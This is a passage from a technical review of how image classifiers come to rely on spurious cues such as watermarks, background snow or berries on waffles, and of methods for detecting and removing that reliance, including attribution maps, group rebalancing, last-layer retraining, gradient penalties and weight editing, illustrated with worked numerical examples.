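Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. The result should be close to 100%. None of the five methods they tried (input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%.

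Making the cue more visible didn't reliably help. Enlarging the watermark increased its SHAP attribution, but no other combination of method and cue showed a consistent trend. This is a serious weakness for discovery, because people need the most help with cues they can hardly see.

A model that uses a cue like berries also uses real evidence about the dish. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so that the bird alone could give an accuracy of at most about r. The cue's minimum share of the credit can then be calculated with Shapley values. With neither cue nor bird, accuracy is 0.5. Adding the cue first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy by at least 1 − r. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 90% when r is 0.6 and 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP followed this downward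 trend for watermarks, and input gradients did so on the images that had the watermark. For the other alterations, the maps showed no such trend.

The methods were also better at detecting a watermark on images that had one than at showing that its absence mattered on images that didn't. LIME, for instance, works by hiding parts of an image, so it can remove a watermark but can't add one.

### A sheep called a cow

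Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe an error caused by a missing cue. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows.

A Grad-CAM map of one of these sheep mainly highlighted the sheep. The map may fairly represent the evidence in the picture, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain the error into thinking that something about the animal looked like a cow. A map could in principle highlight the empty corner, and Zhou and colleagues would count that as correct, but it would be hard to interpret. It would also be possible only because the square always appears in the same place. A map couldn't highlight missing berries this way, because they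 have no particular place on the plate.

The solution that Bacha and George propose is to draw the map on the training images. Their method, training feature attribution, has three steps:

1. Take the misclassified photograph with its correct label, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Do the same for each training image.
2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test photograph's gradient:

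   S(train, test) = cos(∇_θ L(train), ∇_θ L(test))

   where L is the loss and θ stands for the weights. If S is positive, a small training step on that image should also lower the loss on the test photograph. If S is negative, it should raise it.
3. For the training images with the strongest influence, compute the gradient of S with respect to each pixel, and average it over noisy copies as in SmoothGrad.

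For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. Similarly, if the classifier labels a waffle "pancakes" because it has no berries, the most influential training images might be waffles with berries, with the maps highlighting the berries.

The method can also point to causes other than a spurious cue. When a network classified another sheep as a dog, the two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep together. The map highlighted the dog in the second image.

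Bacha and George tested how common a cue must be before the method detects it. In a small training set of dogs, ships and cars, they varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, then added the patch to test images of ships. As the share of patched dogs grew, the network classified more of the patched ships as dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the training-image maps fell inside the patch.

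Dogs without the patch remained recognisable until nearly all the training dogs had one, because until then a missing patch was only weak evidence against "dog". If no other class has the patch and half of the dogs do, its absence lowers the log-odds of "dog" by only ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. The reduction grows to ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 if 95% of the dogs have it. Errors caused by a missing cue should therefore be uncommon unless almost every image in the class has the cue.

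Some evidence also suggests that the highlighted pixels matter for training. The researchers kept only 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour and took one more training step. With the 20% that the map ranked highest, the loss on the test photograph fell by 0.078 on average, while with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. However, this tested a single step, not a full retraining. The square also came from the researchers themselves, so the example doesn't show that people would recognise a cue they had never thought of.

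*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a way to find cues whose absence counts in favour of a class, without searching the training set. People usually compute a class's attribution map on images of that class, which seldom contain such cues. The method instead computes the map on images of other classes. For example, a map of the pancake score on berry-topped waffles could show the berries as negative, which would suggest that berries count against pancakes and that their absence helps. Nobody has to suspect the berries beforehand, but the map must distinguish negative from positive values. According to the paper, a negative region isn't proof by itself, partly because the maps are noisy.

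### What errors give away

Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on an image that contains the suspected cue, and for the class associated with that cue. Someone examining pancakes misclassified as waffles often does both without suspecting a cue, because many of those photographs contain berries, and berries are associated with the predicted class, waffles.

In the invented test set of 1,000 pancake photographs, berries appear in 10% of the photographs but in half of the 60 errors. Ten photographs chosen at random have a 35% chance of including no berries, while ten errors chosen at random have about a 0.1% chance. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that a person sees only images without the cue, so it is too pessimistic when someone examines the errors.

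*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses misclassified images to search for spurious cues automatically. It splits a trained network's features into concepts and computes which changes to those concepts would correct each misclassification. These corrections tend to strengthen a spurious concept in images that the classifier wrongly left out of a class, and weaken it in images that it wrongly included. For example, if a classifier associates berries with waffles, correcting a missed waffle without berries would strengthen the berry concept, and correcting berry-topped pancakes mistaken for waffles would weaken it. The method therefore also covers errors caused by a missing cue. It needs correct class labels but no labels for the cue. In principle, a real feature of waffles, such as their grid, could follow the same pattern, so a person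 still has to judge which concepts are spurious.

Errors help reveal a cue only if people notice what the errors have in common. In the husky study, the students saw both errors among the ten photographs from the start, but fewer than half mentioned snow before they saw the explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* also cites an earlier study of a text classifier in which people looked at many mistakes without noticing serious problems in the data.

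The choice of examples also matters. In another experiment in the same paper, crowd workers compared two text classifiers, one of which relied on details such as email headers. They picked the better classifier more often when an algorithm chose examples that together covered the most important features than when the examples were random. The paper does not explain how to choose images this way.

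### Pooled maps

Most of the negative results concern people who look at maps one at a time. Pooling many maps can reveal a pattern that is too faint or too odd to notice in any one of them. In the clearest success so far, clustering revealed blue padding around aeroplane photographs that researchers had missed in individual maps. Achara and colleagues single out that study because it needed no prior knowledge of the cue, unlike other methods that combine maps over concepts or regions, which people must define or outline.

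*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) pools maps from 1,000 or 2,000 test images at a time, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It reduces each map to 56 by 56 cells, then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to describe every map as a sum of eight shared patterns. Different patterns can represent different shortcuts in the same model. But like OSCAR, the method needs a model that predicts a suspected attribute, so it finds where in the image a suspected shortcut operates rather than discovering the shortcut itself.

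Automatic grouping also depends on isolating the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Newer explainers

The studies from 2020 to 2022 tested older methods, mostly on convolutional networks, and newer methods may do better. Schinagl and colleagues tested their trained explainer, a second network that produces the map, on a planted cue. They trained an ImageNet-trained vision transformer for one more epoch, with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses. It then correctly classified every test image of sunglasses that had a circle.

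The explainer had been trained on the original transformer, with no examples of the circle. Its first map highlighted the usual features of the class. The researchers then adjusted the explainer on that one image for up to five steps, using the altered transformer's responses, and the bright region moved to the circle.

The final map is correct, and the extra steps are quick, with three taking about half a second for this type of transformer. But the explainer's normal mode skips these steps, and here it would have produced a clean, plausible map of the wrong thing. An explainer should therefore be retrained or adjusted whenever the classifier changes. The test was also easy, because the images contained the cue, every training image of the class had it, and the researchers knew where to look. They show examples but give no success rate, so the result is good evidence that maps can confirm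 a suspected cue but little evidence that they can reveal an unsuspected one.

Some newer tools look for cues without mapping the misclassified photograph. *DEXTER* (2025) generates images that strongly activate a classifier's features and uses a language model to describe what the classifier relies on. For the ImageNet class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. This finding could surprise the people who built the model, and it fits the earlier result that replacing the huskies with schnauzers changed the prediction.

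### What recent user studies measure

A convincing test of discovery would give people a faulty model and maps without telling them about the cue, then check whether they find it more often than people without maps. Recent user studies mostly measure something else. In the *DEXTER* study, 100 crowd workers judged how well the generated images matched the regions the classifier attended to. This tests whether an explanation fits the model, which is necessary for discovery but not enough. The interviews by Labarta and colleagues also fall short of this test because the cues were easy to see.

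For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from three differently trained models. They said whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings can't show whether people would find a fault in the model, and a map that increases trust is harmful if the model relies on a spurious cue.

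The design in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer. Participants study a few predictions with explanations and then predict what the classifier will answer for seven new images. One task repeats the wolves and huskies. The classifier gets half of the examples wrong, so knowing the animals is no advantage. A participant who has understood the role of snow will predict "wolf" for a husky on snow. This is a better test than asking for opinions, because it measures what people have learned about the classifier. However, it still uses a cue that is easy to see once somebody looks for it.

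### Trying the method on a planted cue first

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers use a map to look for unknown cues, they train a model that is certain to use a known cue and check that the planned method highlights it. For the food classifier, developers could assign random labels to some photographs, add a small sticker to those labelled "waffles", train a copy of the network on them and compute its maps. If the maps don't highlight the sticker, the lack of a suspicious region in the real classifier's maps is no reason to think that classifier is sound.

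The developers also need to test a normal model to check for false alarms. They can add the sticker to test photographs and compute maps for a network that never saw it in training. If the sticker is bright in those maps too, the method responds to stickers whether or not the classifier relies on them.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a graded version of this test. It adds a solid block of colour, a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers rely more on the block, a good method should give less attribution to the real concepts in the image. Testing several levels is more informative than testing one, because a cue like berries appears in only some of the training photographs.

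The planted cue should also resemble cues that might be in the data. A method that finds a sticker may still miss a blurred background, a colour cast or the lighting in one restaurant, so developers should plant at least one cue without a clear outline.

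## Fine-tuning on images that break the link between cue and class

Once paired images have shown that berries cause the pancake errors, the obvious fix is to fine-tune the classifier on photographs in which berries no longer predict the class. The fifth premise was that this improves the classifier's performance on the photographs users give it. Whether it does depends on how often each dish appears with berries in those photographs and on what the network learns to rely on instead of berries.

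### Balancing the four groups

The photographs fall into four groups, by class (waffle or pancake) and cue (berries or no berries). The constructed training set has 600 waffles with berries, 400 waffles without, 100 pancakes with berries and 900 pancakes without. Berries predict waffles because there are too few berry-topped pancakes and plain waffles.

Suppose someone adds 500 of each. Both classes then have 600 photographs with berries and 900 without, so the presence of berries adds ln(0.4/0.4) = 0 to the log-odds, and their absence adds ln(0.6/0.6) = 0. Giving weight to berries therefore no longer reduces the training loss.

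Adding only berry-topped pancakes, the photographs the classifier gets wrong, would unbalance the classes. It would take 1,250 of them to bring berries up to 60% of the pancakes, leaving 2,250 pancakes to 1,000 waffles. The classifier would then learn to favor pancakes by ln(2.25) = 0.81 in log-odds, regardless of what the image shows.

The easier alternative is to keep 100 photographs from each group and discard the other 1,600. That leaves too few to train a whole network, but it can be enough to train the last layer.

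New photographs can also bring in new cues. If all 500 berry-topped pancakes come from one café, the café's plates will predict pancakes. The held-out set used to judge the repair can have the same problem, so it needs all four combinations of class and cue, with real photographs of plates that don't appear in the training set.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

If group g makes up a share p_g of the photographs and the classifier gets a share a_g of them right, then

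average accuracy = Σ_g p_g a_g

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

Researchers usually take the shares p_g from the original training set. A classifier can then raise its average accuracy by using the cue, but its reliance on the cue shows up as low worst-group accuracy.

Setting the berry weight to zero corrects the classification of the earlier pancake photograph, whose shape alone makes pancakes 77% likely. But it causes an error on a photograph of a berry-topped waffle whose shape slightly favours pancakes, by 0.3 in log-odds. The berries used to bring the log-odds of waffles to 1.49, so the classifier correctly labelled the photograph as waffles, with 82% probability. With the weight at zero, that probability falls to 43%.

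To see how such gains and losses add up, suppose the shape evidence follows a bell curve that favours the correct class by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The accuracies are then:

| Group and its share of the training set | Using berries | Ignoring berries |
|---|---|---|
| waffles with berries, 30% | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| waffles without berries, 20% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| pancakes with berries, 5% | 54.1% | 84.1% |
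| pancakes without berries, 45% | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| average, original shares | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| average, four equal groups | 78.9% | 84.1% |

Fine-tuning raises worst-group accuracy by 30 points but lowers average accuracy on the original mix by 3.6 points. If customers' photographs follow that mix, the classifier becomes less accurate for them overall. In the café that puts berries on 60% of the servings of each dish, fine-tuning raises average accuracy from 78% to 84%.

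Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy measure. If the true accuracy is 84% in all four groups and the held-out set has 100 photographs from each, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 80% on average, by chance alone.

### Choosing which images to add

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes SPIRE, a system that identifies spurious cues and reduces a model's reliance on them. It requires images in which people have outlined every object, such as those in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

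The main example for SPIRE is a classifier that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without. When SPIRE covered the people with grey boxes, the prediction changed in 63% of the photographs that showed both a person and a racket. For one of these photographs, an attribution map suggested that the person didn't matter, yet the classifier missed the racket once the person was gone.

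SPIRE ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects that appear together in at least 25 training images. In 29 pairs, removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. The median over all pairs was 7.7%, so the grey boxes themselves are unlikely to explain the high rates in those 29 pairs.

Some of the 29 pairs are predictable, such as forks and dining tables. Others would not show up in a count of which objects occur together. People appear in 54% of all photographs and 54% of those with a toothbrush, but the classifier still used people to detect toothbrushes. In another pair, the classifier treated a cat as evidence against a tie.

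For the repair, SPIRE edits images that contain both objects. If the cue is more common with the class than overall, it makes δ copies with the cue removed and δ copies with the class object removed, where δ solves

B/(B + S + δ) = (M + δ)/(M + N + δ)

B is the number of images with both the class object and the cue, M with only the class object, S with only the cue and N with neither. The left side is the share of images with the cue that show the class object, and the right side is the same share for images without the cue. With the waffle numbers (B = 600, M = 400, S = 100, N = 900), δ is again 500.

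Counting the images in each group matters because edits that seem sensible can leave much of the link between cue and class in place. An older method, for example, randomly removes either the class object or the cue from each image. Starting from 90 images with both, 10 with only the class object, 10 with only the cue and 90 with neither, it produces groups of 90, 55, 55 and 110. The class object still appears in 62% of the images with the cue and 33% of those without.

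Plumb and colleagues retrained only the last-layer weights of the affected classes and tested the retrained model on real photographs. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that don't. In the balanced tests, the cue appears in half of the images with the object and half of those without it.

| Test | Before | After |
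|---|---|---|
| COCO, original mix | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, balanced, average over the 29 cues | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel (objects in unusual settings) | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense (objects in unusual settings) | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| runway or street, original mix | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| runway or street, balanced | 48.9 | 83.2 |

The balanced COCO result improved for 21 of the 29 cues, but the average gain was small, at 1.1 points. Plumb and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between images of an object with and without its cue shrank by 14% on average. This is weaker evidence because, as they point out, the gap also shrinks when the classifier gets worse on the easy images. The runway result, where the cue was aeroplanes, is much more convincing. Removing the aeroplanes had changed half of the runway predictions.

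### Retraining only the last layer

SPIRE worked better when it retrained only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) explain why that can be enough in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of composite bird pictures with mostly matching backgrounds. It correctly classified 73.8% of the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, that figure rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained without backgrounds. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%.

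The networks had therefore learned what the birds look like, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's class scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which is the same kind of addition the berry arithmetic assumes.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows.

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way.
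2. Take a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, and compute the network's features for each image.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Only the held-out images need labels for the cue. On Waterbirds, about 500 were enough.

| Data | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
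|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

As in the berry calculation, accuracy rises a lot for the worst group and falls slightly on average. Step 2 was less effective with balanced images from the training set, giving worst-group accuracies of 90.2% and 80.7%, so setting some images aside before training starts is worthwhile.

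Retraining only the last layer can't add features that the network never learned. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, a dataset with fewer than 5,000 training images. Alavi found the same limit in 2026, using edited images instead of group labels. Retraining the last layer of a pretrained network brought worst-group accuracy to 95.7% with two planted cues, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. When the network was trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four planted cues, retraining the last layer reached 19.0% and retraining the whole network reached 71.3%.

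Balanced groups also become hard to find as the number of cues grows, because each new cue doubles the number of groups. If four independent cues each agree with the class 95% of the time, all four disagree with it in only about one photograph in 160,000.

*Spuriosity Rankings* fine-tunes the last layer on the images of each class that show the least of that class's spurious cues, which avoids having to label every image. It reports that this closes most of the accuracy gap between images with and without the cues, with little loss of overall accuracy. For waffles, the method would select plain waffles. It wouldn't deliberately select pancakes with berries, because berries aren't a cue for pancakes, so somebody would still have to find those.

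### Painting out the cue

*Robustar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes software for removing spurious cues by hand. For a misclassified test photograph, the software suggests which training images most influenced the prediction and shows which parts of each image the classifier relied on. The user paints over the spurious pixels, with help from a program that outlines objects. The software then fills the painted region with random noise and continues training the classifier on both the original and edited images.

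A consistency penalty discourages the network from giving the two versions different class scores. If x is the original, x̃ the painted copy, y the label and S the list of class scores, the training loss has the form

loss(S(x), y) + loss(S(x̃), y) + λ D(S(x), S(x̃))

where D measures how far apart the two lists of scores are and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty rewards equal scores with berries and with noise, not equal scores with berries and with bare batter, so the network could satisfy it by treating noise as it treats berries. If the user paints over every berry in the constructed training set, 600 of the 700 noise patches will be on waffles, and noise will predict waffles just as well as berries did. Painting similar patches on plain pancakes would remove that link.

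Chen and colleagues give no accuracy figures for Robustar and refer to separate work on the training method, so the benefit of painting by hand is unproven. However, they rightly recommend testing on photographs from a different source than the training set, because photographs from the same source tend to share the same cues.

### When another cue takes over

A classifier that stops using one cue, such as berries, may depend more on another, such as whipped cream. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars. The background and a second object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops, compared with the training mix, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

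| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| last layer, balanced for background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| last layer, balanced for object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| last layer, balanced for both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| last-layer ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Balancing for one cue made the other more harmful. The effect was modest for last-layer retraining but severe for some other methods. Training the whole network on a subset balanced only for background increased the accuracy drop caused by misleading objects to 36.4 points.

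Alavi explains how this can happen even if the weight on the second cue stays the same. In a simplified linear model, the evidence for the correct class is

M = s_core + Σ s_j (cues that agree with the class) − Σ s_j (cues that disagree)

where each s is the strength of one piece of evidence. Training away a cue that agreed with the class lowers M by that cue's s_j, and the answer becomes wrong if M was positive but no larger than s_j. Take a berry-topped waffle without cream, with +0.5 from its shape, +1.79 from the berries and −1.5 from the missing cream. The total of +0.79 gives the right answer. Without the berries it is −1.0, and the missing cream decides.

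In the same model, worst-group accuracy never falls when another cue is trained away, because the worst group is the one in which every remaining cue misleads. Alavi's results on bird photographs are consistent with this. Training away the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training away both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A partial repair can be worthwhile, but accuracy should be reported for every group because the worst-group figure alone doesn't show which groups got worse.

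Li and colleagues propose the last-layer ensemble in the table. It trains a separate last layer for each type of edit, such as swapped backgrounds, and another classifier estimates how much to rely on each layer for a given image. It worked well, but someone has to know the types of cue beforehand. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that tests on known cues can't show whether a model now uses meaningful features or has moved to a cue nobody has identified. New attribution maps of the remaining errors are one way to look for such a cue.

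### Groups that lose

The waffle dropped from 82% to 43% because its shape evidence was poor. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a cue can do harm even when the core features fully determine the answer.

In their simplest example, the right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many formulas fit this example, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the cue, that formula is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the cue, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is between 0 and 4, the cue brings the coefficient of z₂ closer to its true value of 2, even though z₂ never varied in training.

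They also trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with and without an extra input indicating whether the person wears earrings.

| Group and its share | With the earring input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither, 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| only earrings, 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| only lipstick, 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
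| both, 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Accuracy rose in the two groups where earrings had been misleading and fell in the other two. The last column shows results for the paper's remedy, robust self-training. The model with the earring input labels 50,000 more photographs, and a new model without that input learns from both the original labels and the new ones. This recovered most of the average loss in accuracy and kept nearly all of the gains.

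The result applies less directly to a berry repair, because the network could presumably still detect earrings in the photographs without the extra input. The disadvantage should also shrink with more data, since the gap between the two models narrowed as the training set grew in a similar experiment with handwritten digits.

Retraining can also affect other classes. If berries then add less to the waffle score, the model may label some strawberry-topped waffles "shortcake", an error that would not show up in a test set with only pancakes and waffles.

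### Edited images as new cues

Edited training images can teach the network to recognise the editing. If SPIRE only removed people from photographs of rackets, grey boxes would predict rackets. It therefore makes equal numbers of edited images with and without the class object, so that a grey box doesn't predict whether the object is present. It can't always do this. In the runway experiment, removing aeroplanes couldn't turn a runway into a street, so the grey boxes were as closely tied to runways as the aeroplanes had been. The classifier still improved greatly on real photographs, which suggests that it hadn't simply switched to relying on the boxes.

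Edits that damage the object are more dangerous. In Alavi's bird experiment, some edits pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. When training addressed only the background and 5% of the edits were bird swaps, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A consistency penalty made the problem worse because it trains the network to give the same answer for two different birds. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. Checking a sample of 50 edits of each type was enough to reject the bird swaps.

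Edits don't help if they leave the cue in place, as many of Alavi's generated ones did. Alavi's automated method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars with exact edits, but only 72.0% with generated edits. On CelebA, generated edits gave no improvement. Real photographs avoid both problems, and they are easy to get when the cue is berries, since anyone can photograph pancakes with berries on top. Collecting X-rays of the same disease without one hospital's markings is much harder.

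## Penalising the attribution map or editing the model directly

When suitable new photographs are hard to get, developers can work with the images they already have by penalising the attribution map during training, suppressing the cue inside the network or editing some of the weights. The fifth premise applies here too, because a classifier with a better-looking map isn't necessarily more accurate on the photographs people give it.

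### Penalising gradients in a marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the explanation to the training loss. Someone first marks pixels that shouldn't matter. The mark A_nd is 1 if pixel d of photograph n should be irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, where p_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term adds up the log probabilities of all classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each pixel, and adds up the squared gradients for the marked pixels only. The third is a standard penalty on large weights θ. An unmarked photograph adds nothing to the second term, so people don't have to mark the whole training set.

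Ross and colleagues raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much too high, the network ends up guessing. The usual method, choosing the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out photographs, fails if those photographs contain the same cue, because ignoring the cue then lowers accuracy.

Suppose someone marks the berries in all the waffle and pancake photographs. With two classes, and p as the probability of waffles, the gradient in the second term works out as

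(1 − 2p) ∇(S_waffle − S_pancake)

The penalty therefore acts on the margin, which is what matters for the error, but it is weak when the classifier's confidence is low. For the berry-topped pancakes with a 64% probability of waffles, the factor is −0.28, and squaring it leaves 8% of the full penalty. For a waffle photograph with a probability of 97%, 88% is left. So the penalty acts mostly on photographs classified with high confidence, and little on the close calls where berries determine the prediction.

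Annotators mark each photograph separately, so they can mark strawberries on pancakes but not on strawberry shortcake. A waffle without berries is harder to handle because there is nothing to mark.

The most convincing test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares, accuracy returned to the ordinary level, so the network's behaviour had improved and not just its maps. The task was relatively easy, though, because a square in the corner hides no part of the digit, whereas berries lie on top of the batter.

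Marking a small share of the images can be enough. In another test, a network could classify tiny coloured images either by their corners or by three pixels at the top. Without marking, it always learned the corner rule, but marking the corners made it switch to the top pixels. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the set, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no marks made by hand. They train a network, automatically mark the pixels with the largest gradients, train a second network that avoids those pixels, and so on. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits, the second network ignored the squares, though some later ones went back to using them. With waffles, the second network might well stop using the grid and keep using the berries, so the expert's choice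 matters.

### Correcting maps during training

In explanatory interactive learning, a person inspects attribution maps during training. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) summarise the procedure in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The program shows the person explanations of individual predictions. If a map highlights a spurious cue, the person supplies copies of the photograph with the cue replaced by noise or some other pattern, and training continues with the copies. Someone who replaces the berries this way can check whether the next maps highlight the cream instead.

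Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reveal to Revise* that going through predictions one at a time is slow, so they automate the marking of the cue. People only need to identify a set of images that contain it. A linear classifier then learns to recognise the cue from the network's internal activity, and an attribution map of this linear classifier outlines the cue in each image.

They used such outlines to correct a VGG-16 network trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion photographs. The network relied on ink marks, plasters and rulers beside the lesions. They penalised one cue per round and kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the earlier cues. To test the correction, they pasted each cue into other photographs.

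| Cue | Share of attribution on the cue | Accuracy with the cue pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| ink mark | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% |
| plaster | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% |
| ruler | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original photographs fell only from 80.1% to 79.9%. The maps improved much more than the predictions did, perhaps partly because a pasted plaster can cover some of the lesion. If it does, no repair could bring accuracy all the way back to 80%.

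### Suppressing the cue's direction

Some cues, such as a colour cast, have no outline to mark. Anders and colleagues look for the cue in the network's internal activity instead. Let a be the list of activations that a photograph produces in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate photographs with the cue from photographs without it, and its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v. The product v·a then measures how strongly the cue is present. The projective version of their method replaces a with

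a′ = a − v (v·a − v·z)

where z is the average activation of photographs without the cue. If photographs with berries average 3.0 along v and plain ones average 0.5, every photograph now gets 0.5. This requires no retraining.

The augmentative version sets z to the average of photographs with the cue. During further training, it applies the formula to a random share of the photographs from all classes, so many plain pancakes also get the value 3.0. Because the direction then carries little information about the class, the later layers learn to rely on it less. The effect is similar to adding photographs of berry-topped pancakes to the training set, without having to take any.

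Both versions assume that everything else the network has learned is at right angles to v. Anders and colleagues found a case where this assumption failed. They wanted to remove rounded picture corners as a cue for "stole", a kind of shawl, but all the example photographs showed the same person in the same blue stole. In one later layer, the method mainly reduced the relevance of the stole itself. If every berry photograph also shows cream, the "berry" direction will have the same problem.

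In their skin lesion test, Anders and colleagues studied coloured plasters, which appear only beside harmless moles in ISIC 2019. When they added the plaster direction to a late layer for all images, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while that of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, so the direction strongly affects the diagnosis. Suppressing it returned the probabilities close to their original values, but this is weak evidence of a repair, because they were removing the same direction they had just added. They also used the training images for this test. For real plasters, they show maps of three photographs, in which the plasters lose relevance and the moles gain some.

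Suppression can also damage valid features. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared the projective method with a reactive version that suppresses the direction only under certain conditions, such as when the cue seems to be present. They planted a cue in each of three medical datasets and trained a ResNet-50 on each. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Images and planted cue | Always suppressed, no cue in the images | Reactive, no cue in the images | Reactive, cue in every image |
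|---|---|---|---|
| skin lesions, black circle | 82% | 87% | 60% |
| digestive tract, timestamp | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| chest X-rays, brightness | 72% | 81% | 76% |

The reactive version avoids much of the damage but still loses 27 points when the black circle is present, and some of that loss may be due to the circle hiding part of the picture. For a food classifier, "berries are present" would be the wrong condition because it also holds for strawberry shortcake. The condition would also have to depend on the class.

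### Editing the weights with one pair of images

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) corrects a network with as little as one pair of images, a photograph x̃ with the cue and a cleaned version x that the network already handles properly. The method changes the weights of one layer so that it responds to x̃ as it does to x.

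The layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers k, called the key, by a matrix of weights W, which gives the value Wk. Let k* be the key that comes from x̃, and v* the value that comes from x. The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and Λ is a column of numbers chosen to bring W′k* as close as possible to v*. This is a rank-one change because it is the product of one column and one row. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

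Λ (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k)

Keys unrelated to k* therefore keep their old values, but the values of similar keys change too. A strawberry on shortcake probably produces much the same key as one on pancakes, so an edit that makes the network treat strawberries like bare batter could reduce its accuracy on shortcake.

The best layer to edit differs between networks and datasets. To choose one, Yang and colleagues compute integrated gradients along a path from x̃ to x. For unit i of a layer, with activation h_i and network output f, the attribution is

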